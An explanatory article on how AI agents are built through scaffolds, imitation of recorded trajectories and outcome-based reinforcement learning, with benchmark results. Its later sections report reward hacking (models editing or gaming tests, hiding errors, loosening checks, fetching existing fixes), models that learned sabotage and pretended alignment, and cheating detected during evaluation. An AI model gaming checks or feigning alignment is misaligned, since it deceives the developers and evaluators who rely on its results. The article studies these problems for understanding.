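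Such a script isn't an agent by most definitions. It did well because the models of 2024 could write a repair more reliably than they could manage a project, and because most bug repairs go through the same phases. The result is weaker evidence about tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, or about newer models. Coding products such as Claude Code now leave the order of the steps mostly to the model.

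### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolds have taken on more work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for office work, programming and research, describes the model as the part that makes decisions. The scaffold chooses what information the model sees, runs its tools, stores its memories and handles errors.

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scaffold matters by testing a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, in four scaffolds. They used ClawEval, a set of everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. They also report other models' scores in the benchmark's standard scaffold, a simple loop like ReAct's. Several of those scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

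| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Codex | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | OpenClaw | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Simple loop | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | ZeroClaw | 44.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Simple loop | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Simple loop | 49.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Simple loop | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Simple loop | 75.8 |
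| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simple loop | 80.8 |

The same model solved more than twice as many tasks in the best scaffold as in the worst. The two most elaborate scaffolds did worst, partly because neither easily accepts new tools, so Yu and colleagues had to describe the benchmark's tools to the model in text files. OpenClaw also filled the model's context with much longer prompts. This comparison is a poor test of Codex's programming ability, which is what OpenAI built it for, but it shows that a badly matched scaffold can hide much of what a model can do.

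A better scaffold did much less to make up for a weaker model. In the simple loop, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 41 points below Claude Opus 4.6, and moving it to ZeroClaw raised its score by only 5 points. Yu and colleagues write that recent progress on agent benchmarks has come as much from scaffolds as from stronger models. Their figures don't support this very well, but their table includes both small models and some of the strongest of early 2026, so it is bound to show large differences between models.

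Models differ even more in how consistently they succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% of the tasks on all three attempts, while Llama 4 Scout solved 0.6%. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% at least once, but Gemini solved only 55.9% on all three attempts. All the models ran in the same loop, so the persistence and care must have come mostly from the weights.

Part of that comes from size, but training matters too. Qwen3-Coder has as many parameters as the Thinking model but specialises in programming. It solved 30.4% of the tasks on all three attempts, while the Thinking model solved 14.3%. Developers had trained all of these models further after pretraining, so the scores probably overstate how much a scaffold could get out of a pure predictor.

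### Are readable steps safer?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that putting a weaker model in a scaffold is safer than reaching the same level of ability by training a large model end to end to do whatever leads to good results. The scaffold breaks the task into steps written in ordinary language. He reasoned that people can judge whether each step makes sense, so they depend less on rewarding whatever works, and that a weaker model is less likely to deceive them.

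ReAct describes one household game in which the agent failed because of a false statement in its own thoughts. The agent completed the task after a person deleted that sentence and added a hint to a later thought, which is much easier than correcting a network's weights.

But PaLM wrote its thoughts because they resembled what people write. Developers now train models inside scaffolds by reinforcement learning, so the thoughts also depend on what was rewarded. Yu and colleagues, for example, usually score an attempt only on whether the task succeeded and give every step the same reward. If the attempt succeeds, a misleading thought or a reckless command gets the same reward as a sensible one. People can still read the steps, but they have less reason to trust that the steps explain what the agent is doing.

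Readable steps also protect people only if somebody reads them in time. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack must have made it easier for METR to work out afterwards what the agents were trying to do, but they didn't prevent the attack.

An agent that acts through a scaffold is easier to supervise than one whose every step is hidden inside a neural network. Yu and colleagues built software that sits between the scaffold and the model and records every call, even for complicated products like Codex. They use the records for training, but a monitor in the same place could check each command before the scaffold runs it. This would work however the developer trained the model, as long as the monitor could recognise a dangerous command.

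Christiano's argument has a harder problem, which is that he compared agents of equal ability. On ClawEval, the best of the four scaffolds closed only about an eighth of the gap between a small model and a strong one. A scaffold designed for those tasks might do better, but a developer who wants the most capable agent will combine a strong model, a good scaffold and reinforcement learning. The safer option of scaffolding a weaker model is more realistic for work that always follows the same steps. A company that only wants to repair routine bugs could use a pipeline like *Agentless* with a modest model, and read what it produces at each phase.

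## How much agency can be taught by imitating recorded trajectories?

If a scaffold can't give a model enough agency, a developer can train the model on recordings of agents at work. Each recording, or trajectory, shows what an agent saw, wrote to itself and did during one attempt at a task, and how the attempt ended. Engineers call this method trajectory imitation, or behavioural cloning, and it is usually a form of supervised fine-tuning.

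### From recordings to a policy

Before a model can learn by imitation, a teacher has to do the tasks. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) mentions human experts, strong models and scripts that operate a simulated environment as teachers. In the paper's example, the task is to wash a tomato and put it on the shelf next to the stove. The teacher writes that it should look in the refrigerator, gives the command to open the refrigerator, reads that there is a tomato inside, and continues until the tomato is on the shelf.

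The developer then usually throws away the attempts that failed and trains a student model on the rest. The training program adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[Σ log π_θ(a_t | u, τ_(t−1))]

Here u is the task, τ_(t−1) is everything that happened before step t, and a_t is what the teacher did next, including any reasoning it wrote down. The sum runs over the steps of a recording, and E is the average over recordings. If the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.8, that step adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss, compared with 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

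The history includes the environment's replies, but developers usually don't train the student to predict them. When Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA did so in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the model's score on a software repair test fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. They suggest that long, noisy outputs such as test logs took up capacity the model needed to learn to act. A general agent needs a model of its environment, but predicting every line a computer prints seems to be a poor way to learn one.

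Imitation can make an agent much cheaper to run. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one and repairs the translation until a planning program can solve it. At each step, the system chooses one of 21 repair routines. GPT-5-mini made these choices at first, and a checking program discarded every trajectory that didn't end in a valid plan. After further processing, the researchers had 12,000 to 15,000 choices to train a small model on. With three handwritten rules for the obvious cases, the small model succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini, and the cost of choosing fell from 18 cents per task to 0.4 cents.

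The student in this scheme is close to a pure predictor, because training never runs its actions or rewards their results. But the filter selects the teacher's attempts by their results, so the student learns to predict actions that worked.

### One mistake leads to another

The earlier arithmetic about small errors assumed that the chance of a mistake was the same at every step. With imitation, the chance can rise after the first mistake, because the student ends up in situations the teacher never encountered.

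Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a program to play a racing game by imitating his steering. Because he played well, his kart stayed near the middle of the road, and his recordings rarely showed how to get back from the edge. The program would drift a little, encounter a view it had hardly trained on, steer worse and fall off the track. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that more recordings didn't help, because the new laps looked much like the old ones.

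Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had worked out how bad this could get. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of steps in the teacher's own trajectories, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 30, the extra cost is at most 0.9. It reaches 0.9 if all the student's errors come at the first step and the student never recovers. An average error rate of 0.001 over 30 steps then means a 3% chance of getting the first step wrong, and a wrong first step adds a cost of 1 at each of the 30 steps, so the expected extra cost is 0.03 × 30, or 0.9. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra cost would be 0.03. With 300 steps and the same error rate, the extra cost is at most 90 if the student never recovers, and 0.3 if each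 mistake affects only one step.

This is a worst case, but language agents can fail in a similar way. Kaur and colleagues describe a Llama 2 agent, trained on household tasks, that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched the shelves sensibly at first, then wrote that the roll was in a drawer that didn't exist, and failed the task. The researchers found that such agents often kept getting further off track after a mistake. But Llama 2 is a 2023 model, and today's coding agents regularly fix their own bugs.

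Ross and colleagues proposed a fix called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). They train a student on the teacher's recordings, then let the student act, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. They add these labels to the earlier data, train a new student on everything, and repeat. In the racing game, the student steered the kart while Ross provided the steering he would have used. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the student no longer fell off the track.

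DAgger can replace εT² with uTε, where ε is now the student's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the limit for 30 steps is 0.06 instead of 0.9. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the teacher can't undo it. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

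Understanding AI points out that people can't correct every mistake a language model might make because there are too many. A stronger model can correct them instead, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation. Recordings of programmers and coding agents also have an advantage over recordings of a good driver's laps, because debugging involves many failed tests and the recordings show how the teacher dealt with them.

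### When longer tasks needn't be harder

The factor T² arises partly because the bound counts a penalty at every step, whereas developers usually score an agent's task once, at the end, by whether the program works. If the penalty for failure is 1 however many steps remained, the extra penalty is at most the chance that the student ever departs from the teacher. That chance is no more than εT, or 3% for the 30-step task.

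The remaining T disappears if longer tasks don't give the student more to learn. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. The student chooses from M candidate policies, one of which is the teacher's, and picks one that agrees with all n recordings. A candidate that departs from the teacher in more than a fraction δ of trajectories has at most a (1 − δ)^n chance of passing this test. Adding up the chances for all the bad candidates shows that, with 95% confidence, the chosen student departs from the teacher in at most

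ln(20M)/n

of new trajectories. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, that is 1.7%, whether the task has 30 steps or 3,000. Longer recordings test each candidate on more steps, which pushes the error rate per step down.

So length need not matter if the total score has a fixed range and M doesn't grow with T. M can stay constant if the student is a network that uses the same weights at every step, but not if the student has a separate policy for each step, because the number of combinations then grows exponentially with T.

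Real students meet these assumptions only roughly. A small model may be unable to represent what a large teacher does, and imitating a teacher that acts partly at random takes more recordings. Still, the calculation shows that imitation does not inevitably lead to compounding errors.

### The task or the interface?

Mangannavar and colleagues describe two 2023 projects, AgentTuning and FireAct, that recorded a strong prompted model doing tasks and trained smaller models on the full text it produced. AgentTuning's recordings came from AgentBench, a collection of environments that includes an online shop and a database. The Llama 2 models it trained, released as AgentLM, could then be tested in the same environments with the same commands.

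A student could do well on such tests by learning what each command does, or just by learning which words to type. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming the commands in 16 environments. They didn't change the tasks, what the commands did, or how the prompt described the commands. One version replaced the old names with synonyms and another used meaningless symbols. An agent that understood the commands could read the descriptions and use the new names.

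In the online shop, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had not gone through this training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. The AgentLM models often kept typing the old names. But GPT-5-mini also fell, from 36.2 to 1.3, when symbols replaced the names, so imitation does not explain every large drop in this test.

Gu and colleagues also compared four newer models before and after training them on recordings from AgentGym, another collection of environments. The table gives their success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks. The scores for new names are averages of the two renamed versions.

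| Model | Old names, before training (%) | Old names, after training (%) | New names, before training (%) | New names, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

With new names, three of the four models did worse than before training, and the fourth kept 1.5 points of its 23-point gain. Testing only the old names would have made it look as if training had improved all four.

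ALFWorld is one of the worse cases. In BabyAI, a game in which the agent moves around a grid, renaming lowered the trained models' scores by less than 10 points on average. Gu and colleagues conclude that trained models learn some of the task and some of the interface, and that they often stay ahead of untrained ones even with new names. Training also did damage unrelated to names. Qwen3-14B solved every maze in one environment before training, but only 32% afterwards.

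Companies often update their software, and an agent that depends on old names will break when they do. Gu and colleagues suggest dividing complicated recordings into simpler ones that each teach one tool. Another remedy is to record agents in many different scaffolds.

### A million recordings in mid-training

Singhal and colleagues used recordings from more than ten scaffolds, and did so earlier in training than AgentTuning. Developers now often add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict text that prepares it for work as an agent. GLM-5, a Chinese model, was trained on about 1.55 trillion tokens in this stage.

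Most of NVIDIA's mid-training data shows how people develop software: proposed changes with their discussions, whole projects, edit histories and build logs. The model reads up to 256,000 tokens at once, enough for many entire projects. Agent trajectories make up 10% of the data. There are over a million, with 30 million tool calls, and many come from older teacher models or weren't good enough for fine-tuning. The researchers removed recordings in which the agent had found the solution online or in the project's history, since a model trained on them would have learned to cheat.

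Singhal and colleagues tested what the trajectories contributed by mid-training a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with trajectories and once without. They then fine-tuned both versions, and a third that had skipped mid-training, in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug repairs, the version without mid-training scored 59.7%, the one mid-trained without trajectories 60.5%, and the one mid-trained with them 63.5%. These are single runs, and the researchers warn that differences of a point or two may be noise.

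The benefit was much larger when the model worked in an unfamiliar scaffold. The first of those scores comes from the OpenHands scaffold. In five other scaffolds, the model without mid-training averaged only 45.8% on the same bugs, about 14 points below its OpenHands score. With mid-training on trajectories, it averaged 59.0%, 4.5 points below its OpenHands score. In Codex, mid-training raised the score from 42.1% to 61.1%. We would expect this if varied recordings teach the task more than the interface. But the researchers didn't try the same number of recordings from a single scaffold, so the improvement could also come from having more recordings.

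More mid-training helped further in some respects. After 500 billion tokens, the model scored 7 points higher on bugs in several programming languages than it did without mid-training. A larger model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a test of long tasks, but still failed most of them and did slightly worse on two other tests.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar benefit for agents that search for information. A model with an extra stage of training on agentic data outperformed the same model without that stage under every fine-tuning recipe tested, although the choice of fine-tuning data still made a large difference.

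Singhal and colleagues limit trajectories to between 10% and 15% of the data. They cite evidence that a model which imitates for too long can gain less from reinforcement learning afterwards, and they have seen this in their own training. Developers therefore treat imitation as preparation for learning by trial and error.

### Are 78 recordings enough?

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) claims that a model can learn agency from very few demonstrations if they are good. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, repeating each task until it succeeded. The recordings averaged 42,400 tokens each and totaled about 3.3 million. NVIDIA's trajectories contain about 12,000 times as many tokens.

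The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these recordings. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000 recordings from an existing coding dataset raised the score to only 47.8%, and two other datasets, with 260 and 7,610 recordings, lowered it to 29.2% and 36.7%. The paper reports a 53.7% relative improvement over the model trained on 10,000 recordings, which is a difference of 25.7 percentage points.

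This is good evidence that the choice of recordings can matter more than their number, but weak evidence that 78 recordings can create an agent. GLM-4.5 was already an agent, because its developers had trained it to use tools, and it had already outscored the other three large models in the comparison. The same 78 recordings raised the score of its smaller relative, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which was still lower than GLM-4.5's score without them. The recordings probably taught both models to make better use of their existing knowledge, which was greater in the larger model.

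The gain was also much smaller on other tests. The AgencyBench tests used the same command-line scaffold as the recordings. On seven other measures of coding and tool use in that scaffold, GLM-4.5's average rose only 3.4 points, from 42.1 to 45.6. Without the scaffold, it rose about one point. Xiao and colleagues' example of a query is a request to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku, with replay and a computer opponent. AgencyBench includes a task that fits this description. If that query was among the 78, the model had been trained for part of the test. Even if it wasn't, the training and test tasks were very similar.

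### Who taught the teacher?

Good recordings are scarce because people publish their finished work and seldom record how they did it. A merged change to a program doesn't show the commands its author ran or the ideas that failed. Making the 78 recordings for LIMI took four people and GPT-5. Models can produce millions of recordings, but developers have to separate the good ones from the bad. This is easy when a program can check the result, as in formal planning, and much harder when the result is a business strategy.

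A student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. Filtering can raise this limit somewhat. Suppose a teacher uses a working method in 60% of its attempts and a failing one in the rest. If the developer keeps only the successes, a student that copies them perfectly will use the working method every time. This may partly explain why Mangannavar and colleagues' small model could match or beat GPT-5-mini, although its handwritten rules may also have helped. It still scored up to three percentage points below a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Filtering can't supply a recording of something the teacher has never managed to do.

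Imitation also doesn't explain how the first capable teacher learned to act. LIMI's recordings depended on GPT-5, and if GPT-5 had learned only by copying an earlier model, we would have to ask how that model learned. The chain could start with a prompted predictor like PaLM, which often succeeded in ReAct's household games. A developer could keep the successful attempts, train the model on them, and let it try harder tasks. But training on successful attempts makes the model more likely to repeat what worked, which is already a simple form of reinforcement learning.

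The history of AI agents suggests that imitation alone wasn't enough. In 2023, GPT-4 couldn't reliably finish long tasks when run in a loop. According to Understanding AI, the first agents that consistently could appeared in the second half of 2024, when AI companies were moving more of their training budgets from pretraining to later stages, many of which use reinforcement learning. The models also improved in other ways over that period, so the timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was responsible.

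## How does reinforcement learning on outcomes produce an agent?

Trajectory imitation needs a teacher that can already do the task. Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result.

### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a model to repair bugs. The training program picks one bug and lets the model try to fix it four times, each time in a fresh copy of the project. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. One attempt might start with the failing test, while another might edit the wrong file. After each attempt, a *verifier* (here, the project's test suite) scores it 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

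The developer wants to find the weights θ that maximise the expected score

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where τ is the trajectory of an attempt, R(τ) is its score, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)]

Here h_t is everything the model has seen before step t, and a_t is the action it takes next. Each ∇ log π term is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The training program adds up these changes over all the actions in an attempt and multiplies the total by the attempt's score.

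The environment also affects the score, but it has no term in the sum because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities and the environment's, and only the model's depend on the weights. Developers can therefore train a model to use a compiler or a web browser without describing the program mathematically, as long as they can run it.

Developers usually compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task, because passing an easy test means less than passing a hard one. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE*, use a common formula for this:

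A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A_i is called the *advantage* of attempt i, and it replaces the raw score in the gradient. If the first attempt passes and the other three fail, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for the successful attempt and about −0.58 for each failure. The training program then makes every action in the successful attempt slightly more likely and every action in the three failures slightly less likely.

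If three attempts had passed and one had failed, each success would have an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73, so the rarer result has the larger effect. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

For this reason, training on tasks that are far too hard wastes money. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success. Developers therefore start with a model that already succeeds sometimes, and imitation is one way to produce such a model.

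### Habits that nobody demonstrated

Suppose a model runs the tests before submitting its work in 20% of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those attempts and in 30% of the others, so its overall success rate is 36%. On average, attempts in which it runs the tests score 0.24 above the mean, and the others score 0.06 below it. Training will therefore make the model run the tests more often, until it does so almost every time and its success rate approaches 60%. This can happen even if the developer never recommends running the tests and doesn't know that it helps.

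Planning can become more common in the same way. If attempts that begin by reading the whole specification succeed more often, training reinforces this habit, even though it helps only hundreds of steps later.

The model also trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross had to show his racing program how to steer back from the edge of the track. With reinforcement learning, the program would often drift to the edge during its own attempts. The attempts where it steered back would score better than the ones where it fell, so it could learn to recover without a demonstration.

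The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They started with a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote out solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and simple rules scored the final answer and the format, but not the reasoning in between. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly went back over its earlier steps and tried other approaches. The solutions were also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, since the rules took little account of readability.

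R1-Zero had no tools, so it was more like a student taking an exam than an agent. Its pretraining text must have included many examples of people checking their work, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly draws out existing ones. But R1-Zero showed that scoring the final answer could be enough to train a model to check its work routinely.

Yu and colleagues looked for similar changes in an agent for office tasks that had already learned from a stronger model's recordings. They compared 100 of its attempts before reinforcement learning with 100 afterwards. After reinforcement learning, the agent more often reread what it had written to check it, and it used more of the tools that each task required. In one scaffold, general-purpose shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls as it switched to more specialised tools.

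The agent also got better at recovering from failed commands, but this remained the weakest of the abilities the researchers measured. They suspect that developers may need special data or methods to teach it. One possible reason is that training on outcomes rewards recovery only when the agent makes a mistake, repairs it and then finishes the whole task, which a weak agent rarely does.

### Which action deserves the credit?

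In the simplest version of the method, a successful attempt reinforces everything the agent did, including its mistakes. Improvements can also go unrewarded. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may stop making an intermediate error and still get the same score because it fails at a later step.

Averaging over many attempts helps, because pointless actions should appear in failures about as often as in successes, but it can take a lot of attempts. Suppose a habit appears in half of n attempts, and the success rate is about 50%. The difference in success rate between attempts with and without the habit then has a standard error of about 1/√n. If the habit raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 64 attempts. If it raises the success rate only to 51%, this takes about 40,000. A long task contains many decisions with effects this small.

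The Chinese developer MiniMax argues in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that scoring only outcomes is not enough for attempts that can contain 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions. MiniMax also rewards and penalizes individual steps, for example by penalizing a badly formatted tool command. It gives a bonus for finishing quickly, which encourages the agent to run several tools at once. The training program credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't have caused earlier ones.

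These additional rewards make learning easier, but the model can also pursue each one at the expense of the task. For example, a speed bonus set too high could teach an agent to skip a slow test.

### A full training run at Xiaomi

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger effort by Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, to scale this method. Xiaomi trained two models. Pro uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters for each token, and Flash uses 15 billion of its 310 billion.

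After pretraining, Xiaomi mid-trained both models on recordings of agents doing programming, office, visual and research tasks, mixed with ordinary text and code. This was meant to give the models more ways of approaching a task to try out later. Xiaomi then trained them with a short period of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

In each step of reinforcement learning, Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 25,088. Attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. About 68% of the tasks were programming, 13% visual design and 12% general tool use, with smaller shares for cybersecurity and for following long contexts. Xiaomi did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the attempts in the earlier group of four would have had advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

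Some kinds of task took up to 66 times as long as others, and waiting for the slowest attempts would have left expensive processors idle. When the training program had enough finished attempts, it paused the rest, updated the weights and let the updated model continue them. Many attempts were therefore written partly by a slightly older model. The program corrected for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. At first, it ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 5.

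Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning, excluding pretraining and mid-training, at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. If each run lasted 30 steps, as a timeline of their interruptions suggests, each model made about 750,000 attempts, at roughly $3.50 each for Pro and $1.20 for Flash. For Pro, making the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

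On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. In a later stage, the models learned from several specialised teachers, and Pro's final score was 71.9% and Flash's was 67.9%. In Xiaomi's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73%.

The previous Pro model had scored only 19%. If Xiaomi measured both models in the same way, about 39 points of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which added another 14. Better preparation therefore seems to have contributed more than reinforcement learning, the part of the process that Xiaomi emphasises. All of these figures, including the costs, come from Xiaomi. It has released training environments and a small model, so other researchers can test parts of the method, but they can't verify the costs.

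Xiaomi wanted its models to learn the tasks without becoming dependent on one interface, as some models trained on recordings had. It built several small scaffolds with different tools and ways of managing the context. It had considered training in finished products such as Codex, but these include many instructions that don't affect the score, so a model could learn to ignore those instructions. The model's average score on DeepSWE rose from about 50% to 66% in three scaffolds that Xiaomi had not used for training, including Codex and Claude Code.

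A repair can pass the tests without being good, so Xiaomi also used graders. For most programming tasks, a model trained as a grader looked at all the attempts in a group, ranked the ones that passed, and shifted credit towards the better ones. For example, suppose two of four attempts pass, so that each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has −0.5. The grader gives one passing attempt a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5. The training program multiplies the passing attempts' advantages by these factors, then scales them up so that they still add up to 1. The better attempt gets +0.67 and the worse one +0.33, while the failures stay at −0.5.

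Xiaomi tested this by training Flash on programming with and without the grader. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer until many reached the length limit, and the success rate stopped improving. The model also learned to hide errors and loosen validation checks to pass the tests. With the grader, it made smaller repairs that were easier to maintain, and its success rate kept rising through step 52. Xiaomi also used another set of programming tasks, which the model already passed often. There it multiplied the test result by scores for the quality of the solution and how the model had worked, so better work received a higher reward only if it passed the tests.

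### What does a good score cost?

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of *environments*, each with a task and the software in which the model can attempt it. MiniMax builds them from changes that programmers have made to public projects on GitHub. An agent builds a container that runs the project as it was before the change. This is difficult in languages such as Java and C++ because compilers and libraries have to match. If the change fixed a bug, that fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Another model then checks the task description against the tests and adds any missing information.

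Even then, the tests may be wrong. Xiaomi runs them eight times, before and after applying the official repair, to remove tests with inconsistent results. It also has a coding agent attempt each task four times and an auditing agent judge the results. If an attempt passes but the auditor judges it incorrect, the tests may be missing something. If an attempt fails but looks correct, the tests may require a detail that the task description omits.

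Pro's attempts during training cost about $1.50 each, before grading and updating the weights. If these trial attempts cost about the same, four per task would cost about $6, or $600,000 for 100,000 candidate tasks, not counting the auditor, the engineers or the tasks that turn out to be unusable.

Training agents to program is relatively easy because the software and tests often exist already. Yu and colleagues point out that other fields have far fewer tasks and environments. To train agents for office work, Xiaomi had other agents write local imitations of business software, fill them with consistent files and records, and reset everything after each attempt. Yu and colleagues considered it impractical to imitate websites realistically, so they trained their browser agent on real ones and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether it had succeeded.

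A model can also simulate the environment it trains in. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, trained a model that wrote each tool command and then predicted the tool's reply, while another model judged the completed attempts. The 8-billion-parameter version's average score across three collections of tests rose from 28.5 to 32.9, slightly above the 31.9 of a model of the same size trained in executable environments. The 4-billion-parameter version gained less than a point. A model's predictions can therefore replace some expensive software, but the developer still needs a reliable judge, and the model may learn to act in an environment that works differently from the real one.

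How well reinforcement learning suits a job depends largely on whether a program can score attempts accurately, consistently and with little computation. In one of Xiaomi's security tasks, the model has to find an input that triggers a particular bug. The verifier checks that the input causes a crash of the right type in the right function, because a complicated program can crash in dozens of other ways. This check takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time.

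There is no equivalent test for whether a website is beautiful. Xiaomi has a model compare several designs for the same request and reward the ones that are clearly better, while MiniMax compares pieces of office work in pairs and then applies a list of criteria. These methods train the agent to satisfy the judge, which may favor a confident report whose conclusions are wrong. Xiaomi says results are hard to check reliably during training for scientific research, long game-development projects and work with robots. For open-ended tasks without dependable scores, it relies on teacher models trained on demonstrations.

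Training an agent in business strategy is harder still, because a company may need years to find out whether a plan worked, can't try it 16 times from the same starting point, and won't know how much of the result was luck. Developers can train agents on simulated companies, but the training is only as good as the simulation of customers and competitors.

### Reward hacking

A verifier only approximately measures what a developer wants, and training reinforces whatever behaviour the verifier scores highly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. For instance, a coding model might edit the tests or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

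Xiaomi reports that when it asked a model to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a testing program, the model installed a newer version and read the fixed code. In another case, the model had to correct a misleading error message in an astronomy package, and it downloaded the current file from GitHub. These repairs might pass the tests, but they don't show that the model can find a bug itself.

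Some of this would be sensible in an ordinary job, since an engineer who knows that a fix exists should probably use it. The model isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But if training rewards looking up the answer, the model practises searching instead of the debugging that the developer wanted it to learn.

More training also makes a model more likely to find loopholes. If a model tries a certain trick once in 10,000 attempts, a run of Xiaomi's size will include it two or three times per step. If the trick works and the other 15 attempts at the task fail, the attempt with the trick has an advantage of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, so the model becomes more likely to use the trick again.

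A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may also misbehave on others. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit the scoring of real coding environments. Some then behaved badly in other ways, including attempting sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims. These experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

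Xiaomi's defences against cheating start before reinforcement learning. It found early cases, had the model reconsider its reasoning and continue honestly, and added the corrected recordings to mid-training. It also removed leftover files that could reveal solutions, deleted later versions from each project's history and cut off internet access. It instructed the model not to look up existing solutions.

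A separate agent then searched the environments for remaining loopholes. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't anticipated, and kept finding more after each round of repairs until it could no longer cheat in any environment. During training, Xiaomi regularly audited the attempts, and its graders changed the score to zero when they confirmed that a model had cheated. The share of attempts confirmed as cheating stayed below 2% throughout the final run.

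With more than 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would still be about 500 confirmed cases, and nobody knows how many the graders missed. Punishing the detected cases also doesn't always discourage cheating. Suppose a trick always passes the tests and the graders catch it 90% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.1 points. If the model can solve a task honestly in 20% of attempts, training will discourage the trick. If it can solve the task honestly in only 5% of attempts, cheating earns twice as much as honest work, and training will encourage it. A developer therefore needs especially good detection on the hardest tasks, where its graders are also most likely to make mistakes.

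### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a finished model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its simple ReAct scaffold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account because METR had received sensitive information.

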